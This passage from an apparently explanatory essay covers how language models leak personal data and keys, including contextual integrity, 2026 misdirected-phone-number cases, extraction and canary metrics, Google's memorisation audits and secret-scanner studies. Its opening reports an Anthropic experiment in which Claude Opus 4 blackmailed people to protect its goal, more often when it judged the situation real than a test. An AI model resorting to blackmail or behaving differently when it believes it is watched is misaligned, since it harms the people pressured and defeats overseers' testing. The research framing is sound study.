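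The scenario placed the damaging email right next to the threat and left the agent few other ways to protect its goal, so the rates don't estimate how often agents blackmail people in real offices. Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. An agent could in principle blackmail someone with a memorised secret, but this experiment did not test that.

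### Why an accidental release can still be a breach

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how a disclosure can wrong somebody even when nobody intended it. On this view, privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not to stay hidden. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

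Brown, Lee and colleagues list five features of a flow, any of which can change whether it is acceptable. The tenant's private number from the earlier example shows how they work:

| Feature | When the tenant gives the number to the landlord | When a chatbot gives it to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject (whom the information is about) | The tenant | The tenant |
| Sender | The tenant | The chatbot |
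| Recipient | The landlord | Anyone who asks |
| Type of information | Private mobile number | Private mobile number |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it passes) | For arranging repairs | None that the tenant agreed to |

The information and the person it concerns are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed. Malice is not one of the five features. The stranger may want a plumber and the model may have no goal concerning the tenant, but the number has still reached someone the tenant had good reason to think it wouldn't. The tenant also bears any consequences, such as having to change numbers, whether or not anyone planned them.

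The terms on which information is shared can matter even when everything else stays the same. In an example from Brown, Lee and colleagues, a man texts a crisis line about his mental health. The counsellor may tell the emergency services if the man is a danger to himself or others, but not otherwise. A filter that only recognises types of information can't distinguish these two cases.

Contextual integrity gives clear answers only where a setting has clear norms. People disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot should repeat a phone number from a public record to anyone who asks. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), Novak recalls that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's phone numbers and addresses to every home, and that people considered this normal. Mireshghallah and Li admit that the theory is difficult to put into practice. It is more useful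 for explaining why an accidental leak can be wrong than for deciding what a model should do in each case.

### Phone numbers that chatbots gave out in 2026

In May 2026, the journalist Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* on chatbots that give out real people's phone numbers. A software developer in Israel, for example, began to receive customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. According to Novak's account of the article, the idea that such numbers come from training data is an assumption. The calls show that Gemini directed people to the wrong person, but not whether it recalled the number, found it or invented it.

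The same article covered work at the University of Washington. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a notice from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes it as ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how chatbots can be used to find personal information about individuals, but gives no results. A chatbot could find a phone number through search or recall, so the notice is not evidence that the models had memorised one.

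Novak, who writes for the technology site Gizmodo, then asked five chatbots for his own phone number. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused. ChatGPT gave a former address and a number he had used for many years but no longer had. Both were in a PDF of a public records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016, and ChatGPT appeared to have taken them from there.

Web search is therefore the most likely source in his case, but the match doesn't prove it, because a document from 2016 could also have been in the training data. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one that belonged to a different person with the same name. This suggests a further risk with search, which is that a chatbot can give out the real number of someone other than the person the user asked about.

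#### The Spanish engineer

The most puzzling case came to light in November. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a 39-year-old engineer in Spain who, between August and October, received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses. The first was from a woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Others wanted a used mountain bike, a car wash or a delivery of mangoes.

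Most of the mistakes the engineer could trace came from Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a cook. The mistakes also harmed other people's privacy. A woman who thought she was writing to a clinic sent the engineer her name, her photo and a message about a gynaecological treatment. Her message broke the norms of its setting as much as the calls to him did, and nobody intended either.

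The screenshot shows that Gemini gave out the number, but nobody has established why. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that the engineer has had the number only since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. In the same article, Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it plausible that the assistants are retrieving numbers that some web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, suggests instead that a model may have generated the number without any such record.

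Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) adds that Google also blamed a possible hallucination (an invented answer), and that an ordinary web search for the number found nothing. The failed search is some evidence against a live web page as the source, but the model could still have memorised the number, because a page can disappear after a developer has copied it for training.

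Pure chance can be ruled out with a little arithmetic. Spanish mobile numbers allow at least 100 million combinations. If chatbots picked among 100 million numbers at random and sent *m* callers to them, each number would get λ = m/10⁸ calls on average, and the expected number of people with eight calls would be

10⁸ × e^(−λ) × λ⁸ / 8!

This reaches one when λ is about 0.4, so about 40 million people would have to call invented numbers before we would expect one person to get eight of the calls. Misdirected calls on that scale would almost certainly have been noticed.

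This calculation doesn't rule out Hernández-Orallo's suggestion, because he doesn't assume that models choose digits evenly. They favour some sequences, and the engineer's number may happen to be one of them. The variety of businesses supports his suggestion, since an old company listing should link the number to one firm and not to a pharmacy, a clinic and a bicycle shop. But it would be a surprising coincidence if models from two developers favoured the same number without a common source. One guess that would explain both facts is that many small firms copied a website template containing a sample number. Memorisation, search and invention all remain hypotheses.

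### Tests that separate the causes

Anyone with access to the chatbot could narrow the possibilities by changing one condition at a time.

An investigator can test whether a number came from web search by asking the same question in many new conversations with the search tool on and many with it off. Many attempts are needed because a model may give a stored number in only a small share of its answers. If the number appears only with search on, and a fetched page contains it, search is the source. If it also appears with search off and an empty context, it comes from the weights, and further tests are needed to tell whether the model memorised it or made it up.

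If the number disappears when search is off, the result is less informative. The number could still be in the weights, because a chatbot may refuse to give a number from memory but readily quote one from a page.

An investigator can test for a context leak by removing connected files, saved notes and earlier messages. A better test is to leave everything in place and replace the private string with an invented one of the same format, because deleting a file might change the model's answer for unrelated reasons. For example, if the investigator changes the ending of a home number in a payroll file from 42 to 57, an assistant that then outputs 57 is reading the file, while one that still outputs 42 has another source.

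Varying the recipient tests whether a model takes account of the setting. Suppose an office agent has access to an employee's home address, and the employee, the payroll department, a customer and a rival company each ask for it. An agent that gives the address to all four ignores the norms of the setting, but this doesn't make it malicious. If it gives the address only to the rival, and only when the rival can help it avoid being replaced, that is strong evidence that the disclosure serves a purpose.

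The investigator should therefore also vary what the agent stands to gain, as Anthropic did in its control version. If the context includes an outsider's text, the investigator can remove it to see whether the agent was following the outsider's instructions. A weakness of these tests is that a model may behave better when it concludes it is being tested, as the results for Claude Opus 4 show.

### Whether research pays too much attention to memorisation

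In a paper subtitled "Privacy is not just memorization!", Mireshghallah and Li call the verbatim recall of pretraining data an "overrated" threat. Developers pretrain on enormous, varied datasets, mostly in large batches and with few passes, which makes it hard for a model to store a rare string. Mireshghallah and Li cite Huang and colleagues' finding that exact extraction usually requires a good deal of repetition in the training data. But an agent connected to a mailbox can leak private information without having memorised any of it.

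They argue that researchers have their priorities wrong. They examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and assigned each to one kind of incident:

| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Regurgitation of training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of users' chats by the provider | 43.6% |
| Inference of personal attributes | 5.8% |
| Leaks from the context, including by agents | 2.0% |
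| Collection of scattered public information | 0.2% |

The first figure overstates how much work concerns verbatim memorisation, because the category also includes model theft, attacks that reveal whether a record was in the training data, and differentially private training. Many of the papers also predate chatbots. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, though it agreed with a human check on 96% of a sample of 50. More importantly, a count of papers doesn't measure harm. The count does show how little these conferences had published on agents. At machine-learning conferences, only 4.4% of the papers dealt with any of the last three categories.

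The claim that recall is harmless has weaker support. Mireshghallah and Li state that regurgitation of pretraining data poses no significant risk, especially for text seen fewer than four times, and cite the GPT-2 study by Carlini and colleagues. But Carlini and colleagues extracted a man's phone number and address and treated this as a violation of his privacy. Mireshghallah and Li's argument from repetition also counts against them in the case of keys, because most of the live secrets in the Truffle Security scan they cite appeared on more than one page.

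They do regard fine-tuning as a real risk, because developers use smaller datasets, repeat them more often and may include users' messages. They cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised the memorisation rate from 0–5% to 60–75%. So even if they are right to object to the research on pretraining, a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages has reason to worry about recall.

Their objection is strongest for leaked phone numbers, the kind of harm most people would think of first. A private number that appears on one or two web pages is unlikely to end up in a model's weights, while a chatbot with a search tool can find it in seconds. None of the phone-number cases from 2026 demonstrates memorisation, and the one with the clearest trail, Novak's, leads back to a public document. The objection is weaker for a key that programmers have copied across thousands of pages. An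 attacker who obtains the key from a model does not need the original page or access to anyone's files, and the key may remain in the weights after every copy on the web has gone.

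## Telling recalled strings from guessed ones

A correct phone number in a model's output doesn't prove that the model memorised it. The model could have completed a pattern, copied most of the digits from the prompt or made a lucky guess. The difference matters to developers because deleting a number from the training data stops a model from recalling it but not from guessing it.

The chance that a model gets a number right by luck depends mostly on how many digits it has to guess. If seven digits are unknown, there are ten million possibilities, and ten different blind guesses have a one in a million chance of including the right one. If the prompt supplies all but four digits, the chance rises to one in a thousand. An auditor who then allows ten guesses for each of 3,000 people should expect about three correct numbers from a model that has memorised none of them.

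### Matching output against the training data

The right format is no evidence of recall, since any language model can write something that looks like an email address. A match with the training data is better evidence. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the number of correctly formatted strings and the number that match. It used emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company. A federal regulator published the emails during an investigation, and the Pile contains a processed copy, so models trained on the Pile were trained on these emails.

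The ground truth was the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original emails and the Pile's copy. The researchers tested seven models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, sending 5,000 prompts per run, and collected every string that looked like an email address or a North American phone number.

In an average run with prompts that asked for contact details, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, of which 27 were in the ground truth, and 939 formatted as phone numbers, of which 15 were. Counting by format alone would have overstated the verified leak about sixtyfold. The verified counts are a lower bound, because they exclude real addresses from other parts of the Pile. A higher share of the larger models' addresses was real. With prompts that contained only generic email formatting, 0.3% of the smallest model's addresses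 were in the ground truth, compared with 7.5% of the largest model's. The largest model still invented more addresses, because it wrote about 13 times as many addresses overall.

Over all 63 runs, the models produced 1,843 of the known addresses and 1,091 of the known phone numbers. The chance of recovery depended heavily on how often a string occurred in the training data:

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
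|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2 to 5 | 125 of 39,037 (0.3%) | 199 of 12,889 (1.5%) |
| 6 to 13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14 to just under 50 | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| About 50 or more | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

Even a verified string may be a guess. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce a real email address by joining a first name, a last name and the company's domain, but they count it as a leak because it exposes a real person's contact details. That is a sensible measure of exposure, but not of memorisation. The 13.6% of strings that Subramani and colleagues' largest model reproduced likewise measures exposure rather than memorisation.

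The high rates in the table's bottom row point to recall, because guessing from a general pattern should work about equally well for a number that occurred once and one that occurred 50 times. But the models produced about 1.5% of the phone numbers whether these had occurred once or five times, and many of those hits could be guesses. Companies often hold blocks of numbers that differ only in the last four digits. A model that had learned only the first six digits of such a block could make 150 different guesses at the rest and hit 1.5% of the real numbers in it. Makhlouf and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

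### Producing a string within n attempts

A single match also doesn't show how readily a model produces a string. The number of attempts an adversary needs, which Hayes and colleagues calculate in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, does show this. If a model produces the string with probability q on each attempt, the number of attempts n needed to see it at least once with probability P is

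n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

An auditor who has the string can calculate q without making the attempts, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token.

In one example, Pythia-12B had to produce the next 50 tokens of an email. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, then picked a wrong token where the correct one was second most likely, and did not return to the original text. With sampling, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly, so a user would need about six attempts on average, or 14 for a 90% chance of success.

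Such near misses are common. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia-2.8B, while sampling with enough attempts could extract about 9%. For Pythia-12B, the figures were 3% and 16%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia-1B than from GPT-Neo-1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo-1.3B, whatever the number of attempts.

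Given enough attempts, a model might produce a passage it has never seen. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that was not in the training data. With 500,000 attempts and a required success rate of 90%, Pythia-2.8B could produce 4.4% of the Enron passages and 0.3% of the unseen ones. Spam and office mail may not be equally predictable, but a gap that wide is hard to explain without memorisation.

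Lucky guesses are less of a concern for 50-token passages than for phone numbers, which are much easier to produce by chance. With 10,000 random attempts, a model that has stored nothing will guess four unknown digits 63% of the time and seven unknown digits 0.1% of the time. Readers therefore can't interpret an n-attempt result for a short string without knowing the number of candidates.

### Limiting the cues

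The number of candidates depends on the cues in the prompt. In their study of January 2026, Luo and colleagues tried to measure those cues and then exclude them. They define the overlap between a prompt and a target string as

overlap = length of the longest stretch that both contain / length of the target

For phone numbers, the overlap counts only digits. If the target is 555-0142 and the prompt contains the fax number 555-0143, they share six digits in a row out of seven, so the overlap is 0.86. For email addresses, the researchers calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain, then take an average weighted by length.

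They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, using web pages from the models' own training data. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses (527 hits) and 0.23% of the phone numbers (118 hits) when given the preceding 100 tokens. The hits had far more overlap with their prompts than the misses did:

| Type of string | Average overlap, hits | Average overlap, misses |
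|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone number | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rates fell to almost zero in every language. Many of the phone hits followed a fax number or an extension that differed by a digit or two. About half of them were French, because the French pages contained many near-duplicate numbers.

A few hits survived. One English phone number had an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number had 0.33. If a ten-digit number shares only two digits with its prompt, a single guess at the other eight has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, so recall is the most likely explanation. The overlap measure can't rule out every guess, though, because digits like 1234567 are easy to guess from any prompt.

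The study's most convincing evidence is a comparison with 16,826 examples whose email addresses never appeared in the training data. The model completed these addresses about as often as trained ones at every level of overlap. Without this comparison, the high overlap among correct completions would show only that cues were present, not that the model depended on them.

Prompts that gave only a person's name, sometimes with one other contact detail, produced even fewer correct answers. About 80% of the correct email addresses were at Gmail, and the part before the @ was usually made from the owner's name. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and in each case the prompt included an email address that contained the number's digits.

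### Whether earlier studies overstated leakage

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated the privacy risk, and they have a good case for email addresses. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave a 20-billion-parameter model the names of people in the Enron emails, and it got 109 of 3,294 email addresses right. Only 40 of the 109 exactly matched the way the name and address appeared together in the training text. They also note that email addresses are easier to guess than phone numbers.

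The same experiment gives stronger evidence of recall for phone numbers. The model gave the right number for 25 of about 3,100 people, and their names contain no digits to guess from. Unless several of these people shared an office line that the model gave to everyone, it must have stored some link between name and number. The objection that a model could guess from cues is weaker still for access keys, since nothing in ordinary code would let it work out a random 40-character string.

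The low rates may also not apply to current models. The largest model in the cue-controlled study has 13 billion parameters and belongs to a family much older than today's leading models. In the Enron tests, the share of real addresses in the output rose steeply with model size.

Luo and colleagues also used greedy decoding and allowed 15 new tokens, so each prompt got one short answer. Greedy decoding missed most of the passages that Hayes and colleagues could extract from Pythia with repeated sampling. An attacker who tries a few dozen times may well get a string that the cue-controlled test misses.

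*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group, mainly studies models that fill in text in several passes. For comparison, the group also fine-tuned an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter model on the Enron emails. Given 10,000 attempts, this model had at least a 50% chance of producing each of 213 of the 3,000 email addresses and each of 5 of the 3,000 phone numbers.

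That is about 7% of the addresses, from a much smaller model than the one that completed 1.08%. The comparison is loose because fine-tuning on the emails just before the test makes recall easier, and a name in the prompt could have helped even though the researchers excluded prompts containing a second email address. The phone result could even be guesswork, because 10,000 random attempts at four unknown digits would also pass the 50% mark. Still, a near-zero rate under greedy decoding clearly doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can make many attempts.

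Limiting cues can also exclude real recall. Many people's email addresses consist of their name and their employer's domain, and the preceding text often contains both. A model may have memorised such an address from hundreds of signatures, but the test excludes it because the model could also have guessed it. The low-overlap figures may therefore greatly understate how much the model has memorised.

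The comparison with unseen strings avoids this problem because it keeps the high-overlap cases and tests whether training made any difference to them. Training apparently made little difference for this family of models. But with hit rates of around 1% and fewer than 17,000 unseen examples, the comparison could miss a modest number of memorised strings among the guesses. Luo and colleagues also repeated their cue analysis with GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails, where the average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses. Cues seem to explain less there than in the multilingual data.

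The study is right that a high hit rate without a check for cues is poor evidence of memorisation. It doesn't show that memorisation of personal data is negligible in general, and some of the strings it reclassifies as guesses would be just as useful to a stalker as recalled ones.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour on a text to guess whether that text was in the training data, even if the model never reproduces it. Most methods work because training lowers the model's loss on the texts it is trained on. The simplest method uses that loss alone. Others compare it with how well the text compresses, with a second model's loss on the same text, or with the model's loss on slightly altered copies.

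This method could reveal traces too weak to appear in any output. The tester must already have the text, so the method suits someone checking whether a developer used a page with their phone number on it, but is little help to a thief looking for an unknown number. A positive result also doesn't show that the model stored the number, because the surrounding words alone may have produced the result.

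Luo and colleagues tested eight methods of telling training passages from unseen ones, using about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, in 25 languages. They scored each method by how often it would pick the training passage from a random pair containing one of each. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the methods scored between 0.50 and 0.60. These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers replaced any score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score.

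The signal was probably weak because seeing a passage once or a few times lowers its loss by much less than loss already varies between passages. An email address also makes up only a few tokens of a passage, and where the cues are strong, the model predicts unseen addresses well too. Heavily repeated passages are easier to detect. In the goldfish-loss experiments, which repeated some passages 50 times, a compression-based method recognised most of them with very few false alarms.

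A score near 0.5 doesn't exclude a few strongly memorised passages. A method that recognised one training passage in a hundred with certainty and guessed at random on the rest would score 0.505. A stricter test, which allows one false alarm per thousand unseen passages, is more informative. On this test, the eight methods recognised between 0.15% and 0.37% of the training passages for the largest model, so at most a few passages in a thousand stood out, if any did.

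Membership inference can also mean detecting whether a document is in a database that a chatbot searches, rather than whether a model was trained on it. Makhlouf and colleagues report scores of up to 0.90 for an attack of this kind.

### Canaries and exposure

The strongest test starts before training. A developer generates a random string, called a canary, puts it into the training data and later checks whether the model prefers it to similar strings that were never there. Since the string is random, the model can't work it out from a name, a city or a neighbouring fax number. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method together with a measure called exposure:

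exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

The candidates are all the strings that the developer could have inserted, and the canary's rank is its position when the model sorts them from most to least probable. A canary with seven random digits has ten million candidates. If the model ranks the canary first, the exposure is log₂ 10,000,000 − log₂ 1, or about 23 bits. If it ranks the canary 1,000th, the exposure is about 13 bits. With four random digits, the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits.

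A random string the model has never seen has about a one in 2ᵉ chance of reaching an exposure of *e* bits. It would reach 10 bits about once in a thousand times and 23 bits about once in ten million. An auditor can therefore tell directly from the exposure whether a result is too good to be a guess.

The comparison with other candidates is essential because a low loss alone is weak evidence of memorisation. A decent model assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to four random words, whether or not either phrase was in its training data.

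In an early experiment, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a random nine-digit number to a small collection of financial news, then trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on the combined text. The model ranked the true number first among a billion candidates and made it about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Greedy decoding from the words before the number would still have missed it, because the number began with 2 and the model's most probable first digit was 0.

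An attacker could extract the number when its exposure was high. The researchers wrote a search program that explores the most probable partial strings first, and tried it on models that had memorised a canary to different degrees. With about a billion candidates, the maximum exposure is 30 bits, but their method of estimating it can give higher values when the canary is much more probable than the other candidates. The search always found the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits, and never when it was below 31.

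They also tested real secrets by training separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. They measured the exposure of ten such numbers, which ranged from 10 to 52 bits, and the search recovered three of them. These were small models trained repeatedly on one person's mail, so the success rate is weak evidence about a large model trained on the web.

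A test at Google gave a more reassuring result. Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, used a model trained on millions of users' messages. The researchers inserted canaries, which were phrases of random words, between one and 10,000 times into about a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorisation. Canaries inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10 bits. At that exposure, the model still ranks a billion or more phrases as likelier than a canary with three random words.

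#### What a canary can miss

A canary shows whether a model stored that canary. How well this predicts whether the model would also store a customer's phone number depends on how alike the two are, and recent work from OpenAI suggests that small differences matter a great deal. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. In some versions the researchers left the code visible in the original email, and in others they blacked it out.

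When the code was visible in the input during training, the models learned to copy it but failed to recall it once it was gone, even after extensive repetition. When the code was hidden, a model could lower its loss only by storing it, and recall could become reliable. A company that fine-tunes a model on support chats should therefore check whether a customer's number appears in the message the model reads or only in the reply it learns to write. Canaries of the wrong type would lead the company to underestimate or overestimate the risk.

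The other canaries in the training data also affect measured exposure. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes that appeared twice had clearly higher exposure when other canaries in the same training run appeared up to 64 times. When every canary appeared only twice, exposure was no higher than for codes the model had never seen. Perhaps the frequent canaries had taught the model to predict codes in this position. Canaries seen a few times near the end of training could also show more exposure than ones seen far more often early on. The researchers recommend testing with the code visible, with it hidden and with another code in its place, and varying the timing and mix of canaries.

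Only someone who controls the training can plant a canary, but anyone who can see a model's probabilities can calculate the exposure of a real phone number by ranking it against invented ones. The invented numbers must share whatever the prompt reveals. If the page names the city, they should all have its area code, which leaves seven digits and a maximum exposure of about 23 bits. This method keeps the high-overlap cases that a cue limit throws out, and measures only what the cues don't explain. The result is less certain than with a canary, because the real number wasn't chosen at random. A number with many repeated digits, or one from a block that is common in the training data, can rank high even if the model hasn't memorised it.

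## Separating dummy, corporate and sensitive strings

An auditor can show that a model memorised a ten-digit number without knowing whose number it is. Any published rate of "memorised personal data" depends on the method used to sort such strings. Google's audits of its own models use a tool that sorts them by pattern alone.

### Google's pattern-based tool

To measure memorisation, Google samples passages from the training data, prompts the model with 50 tokens of each and compares the model's next 50 tokens with the original (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The output counts as exactly memorised if every token matches, and as approximately memorised if the edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) is at most 10%.

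Google then runs the memorised outputs through Sensitive Data Protection, a Google Cloud scanning service. It has broad rules for categories such as email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, and it rates each match as low, medium or high severity. Google designed it to miss as little as possible, and it ignores the context around each string. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this leads to many false positives, so its figures are probably overestimates.

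The severity level depends on the category of data. A tenant's mobile number and a pump manufacturer's switchboard number have the same format, so the tool has no basis for rating one above the other. Google has used it on several generations of models:

| Model | Passages tested | High-severity data in memorised output | Lower-severity data in memorised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 10,000 from each source collection | None | Some |
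| Gemma 2 (2024) | A uniform sample of the training data | None | 0.00026% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | A large sample of the training data | None | None |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | More than 700,000 | None | None |

Google gives the Gemma 2 figure of 0.00026% as a share of the memorised data, but it makes more sense as a share of all the passages tested. As a share of memorised data, even one match would require about 385,000 memorised passages. Gemma 2 reproduced fewer than 0.1% of the passages it was tested on, so Google would have needed more than 385 million test passages to find that many. If the figure is instead a share of all the passages tested, at least 0.26% of the memorised passages contained a match, which is a thousand times the stated rate.

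The fall to zero in the later models has at least two possible causes. Google filters certain personal information out of the training data, and its newer models also memorise less text of any kind, so there are fewer memorised outputs that could contain personal data.

### How much a result of zero rules out

Because the tool flags too much, a count of zero is more informative than a small positive count. Yet Google DeepMind concludes only that the rate is low and below its detection thresholds.

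Sample size is one limit. If a test of *n* random passages finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For Gemini 2.5's 700,000 passages, that is about 4 in a million. At that rate, a training set of ten trillion tokens, or 100 billion passages of 100 tokens, would contain about 430,000 passages that lead the model to output personal data. This is an upper bound, and the real number may be far smaller.

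The limit is looser for the share of memorised outputs that contain personal data. If the model memorised one passage in 10,000, the test would have produced only 70 memorised outputs. Finding no personal data in 70 outputs is compatible with a true share of about 4%.

Most random passages also contain no phone number, so they could not have produced a hit. Subramani and colleagues avoided this by testing only passages that they had confirmed contained an email address, IP address or phone number.

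The rule for approximate copies causes errors in both directions. Gemma 3 handles each digit as a separate token, so a ten-digit phone number takes ten of the 50 tokens. If Google counts edits in tokens, a continuation may contain up to five errors, and the tool would still flag a phone number as memorised personal data if the model got the last four digits wrong. An output with the correct number but six other changed tokens would never reach the tool. In Gemma 3, approximate copies outnumbered exact ones by roughly 24 to 1, so most cases depend on this rule.

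Google also tried an attack on Gemini 2.5 that pushes a model out of its normal assistant behaviour. About 59% of 3,750 attempts succeeded, and about 0.2% of the resulting outputs matched training data. That is only four or five outputs, often boilerplate code or web text, which is too few to draw conclusions from about personal data.

VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy, shows why a model that scores zero on this kind of test still needs further testing. Google found no memorised passages in about a million attempts. Researchers later sent the model 200 prompts built from simple templates, and two of the outputs (1%) contained personal information that they could verify elsewhere. Two is a small number, and some of the details could have been guesses, but a test based on 50-token passages would have missed both outputs.

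### Placeholders, samples, test keys and live keys

Strings that look like access keys differ even more in what they can do:

| Kind | What it is | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Text that marks where a key should go, such as "INSERT_KEY_HERE" | Nothing |
| Documentation sample | A string in the format of a key, printed in a manual | Nothing |
| Test-mode key | A key to a service's practice system | Usually change simulated data only |
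| Revoked key | A key that the issuing service has cancelled | Nothing any more |
| Live key | A key that the service still accepts | Anything from reading public data to running a company's servers |

Placeholders and documentation samples are dummy strings, but a test-mode key is not, because it belongs to somebody's account and the service may still accept it. It can even be a live key by the definition used here, although a thief would gain very little by stealing it.

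Programs called secret scanners search code for strings like these. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested scanners on 818 public code repositories in which two researchers had labelled 97,479 candidate strings by hand. Only 15,084 were true secrets, and 4,457 of those were distinct, because the same secret often appeared in several places.

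Basak and colleagues compared nine scanners on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of true secrets found. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%. Gitleaks, a free tool, had the highest recall, at 88%, but fewer than half of its alerts were correct. The third-highest precision was 25%.

The main causes of false alarms were overly general patterns and poor measures of randomness. About 80% of the false candidates were random strings and harmless identifiers, such as the codes that label saved versions of a program. A model's output can also contain such strings, so a long random string in it isn't necessarily a key.

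Filters for placeholders can also do much worse on real text than in development. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for exposed keys. A pattern search flagged 1,380 conversations, many because the model had inserted a placeholder for the user to fill in. To remove these, they trained a classifier on artificial examples. It was 99.7% accurate on further artificial examples, but of the 209 real conversations it kept, a manual check found actual secrets in only 111.

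In at least 84 of those 111 conversations, the user had supplied the secret, so these conversations provide little evidence about memorisation. Counting distinct keys instead of conversations reduces the 84 to 34, because some users had pasted the same key repeatedly.

### Two million candidates and 1,748 valid keys

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest fall from candidates to confirmed keys. The researchers searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites, as crawled in September 2025, for keys to 14 services. A scanner found about 2 million candidates. The researchers then tested each candidate with its service, and 1,748 (0.09%) were valid.

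The share varied enormously between services:

| Service | Candidates | Valid keys | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% |
| Cloudflare (web infrastructure) | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 18% |
| AWS (Amazon's cloud service) | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Stripe (payments) | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram (messaging) | 219 | 186 | 85% |

(The text of the study gives a much lower percentage for GitHub, but it doesn't match the study's own counts.)

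Candidates failed the check for two different reasons. The scanner's pattern for GitHub accepts 40-character strings that many websites use for tracking codes and file fingerprints, so nearly all the GitHub candidates had never been keys. Stripe, OpenAI and AWS keys have distinctive formats, and most of the rejected candidates for those services looked like proper keys, but their owners had cancelled or replaced them before the check. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates (about 21%) were valid.

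An auditor of a language model needs to distinguish these failures. A model that reproduces a revoked key has stored something that was once secret, and could have stored a live key in the same way, whereas a tracking code was never secret. The percentages won't apply to a model's output, because training text can be years old and its keys have had more time to expire.

Even a valid key may give access to very little. Demir and colleagues traced what each of the 119 GitHub keys could reach. Together they reached 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. Individual keys reached between 0 and 3,496. Other keys in the study belonged to a major international bank and to a school-safety system with records on children.

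Owners of exposed keys sometimes misjudge the danger. In nine replies to the researchers' warnings, owners described the keys as safe because they were public by design or could only read data. One company had published an AWS key that could only add records to a single data stream, and accepted the risk that somebody might send junk or run up its bill. That is reasonable if the permissions are that narrow, but several owners did not know what their keys allowed. The developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which manufacturers use in drones and toys, first said that the exposed key could only read public code, then acknowledged that it had full access.

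Demir and colleagues similarly criticise Truffle Security's count of live keys in Common Crawl for not separating keys that are safe to publish from sensitive ones.

### What counted as a real secret in a study of code models

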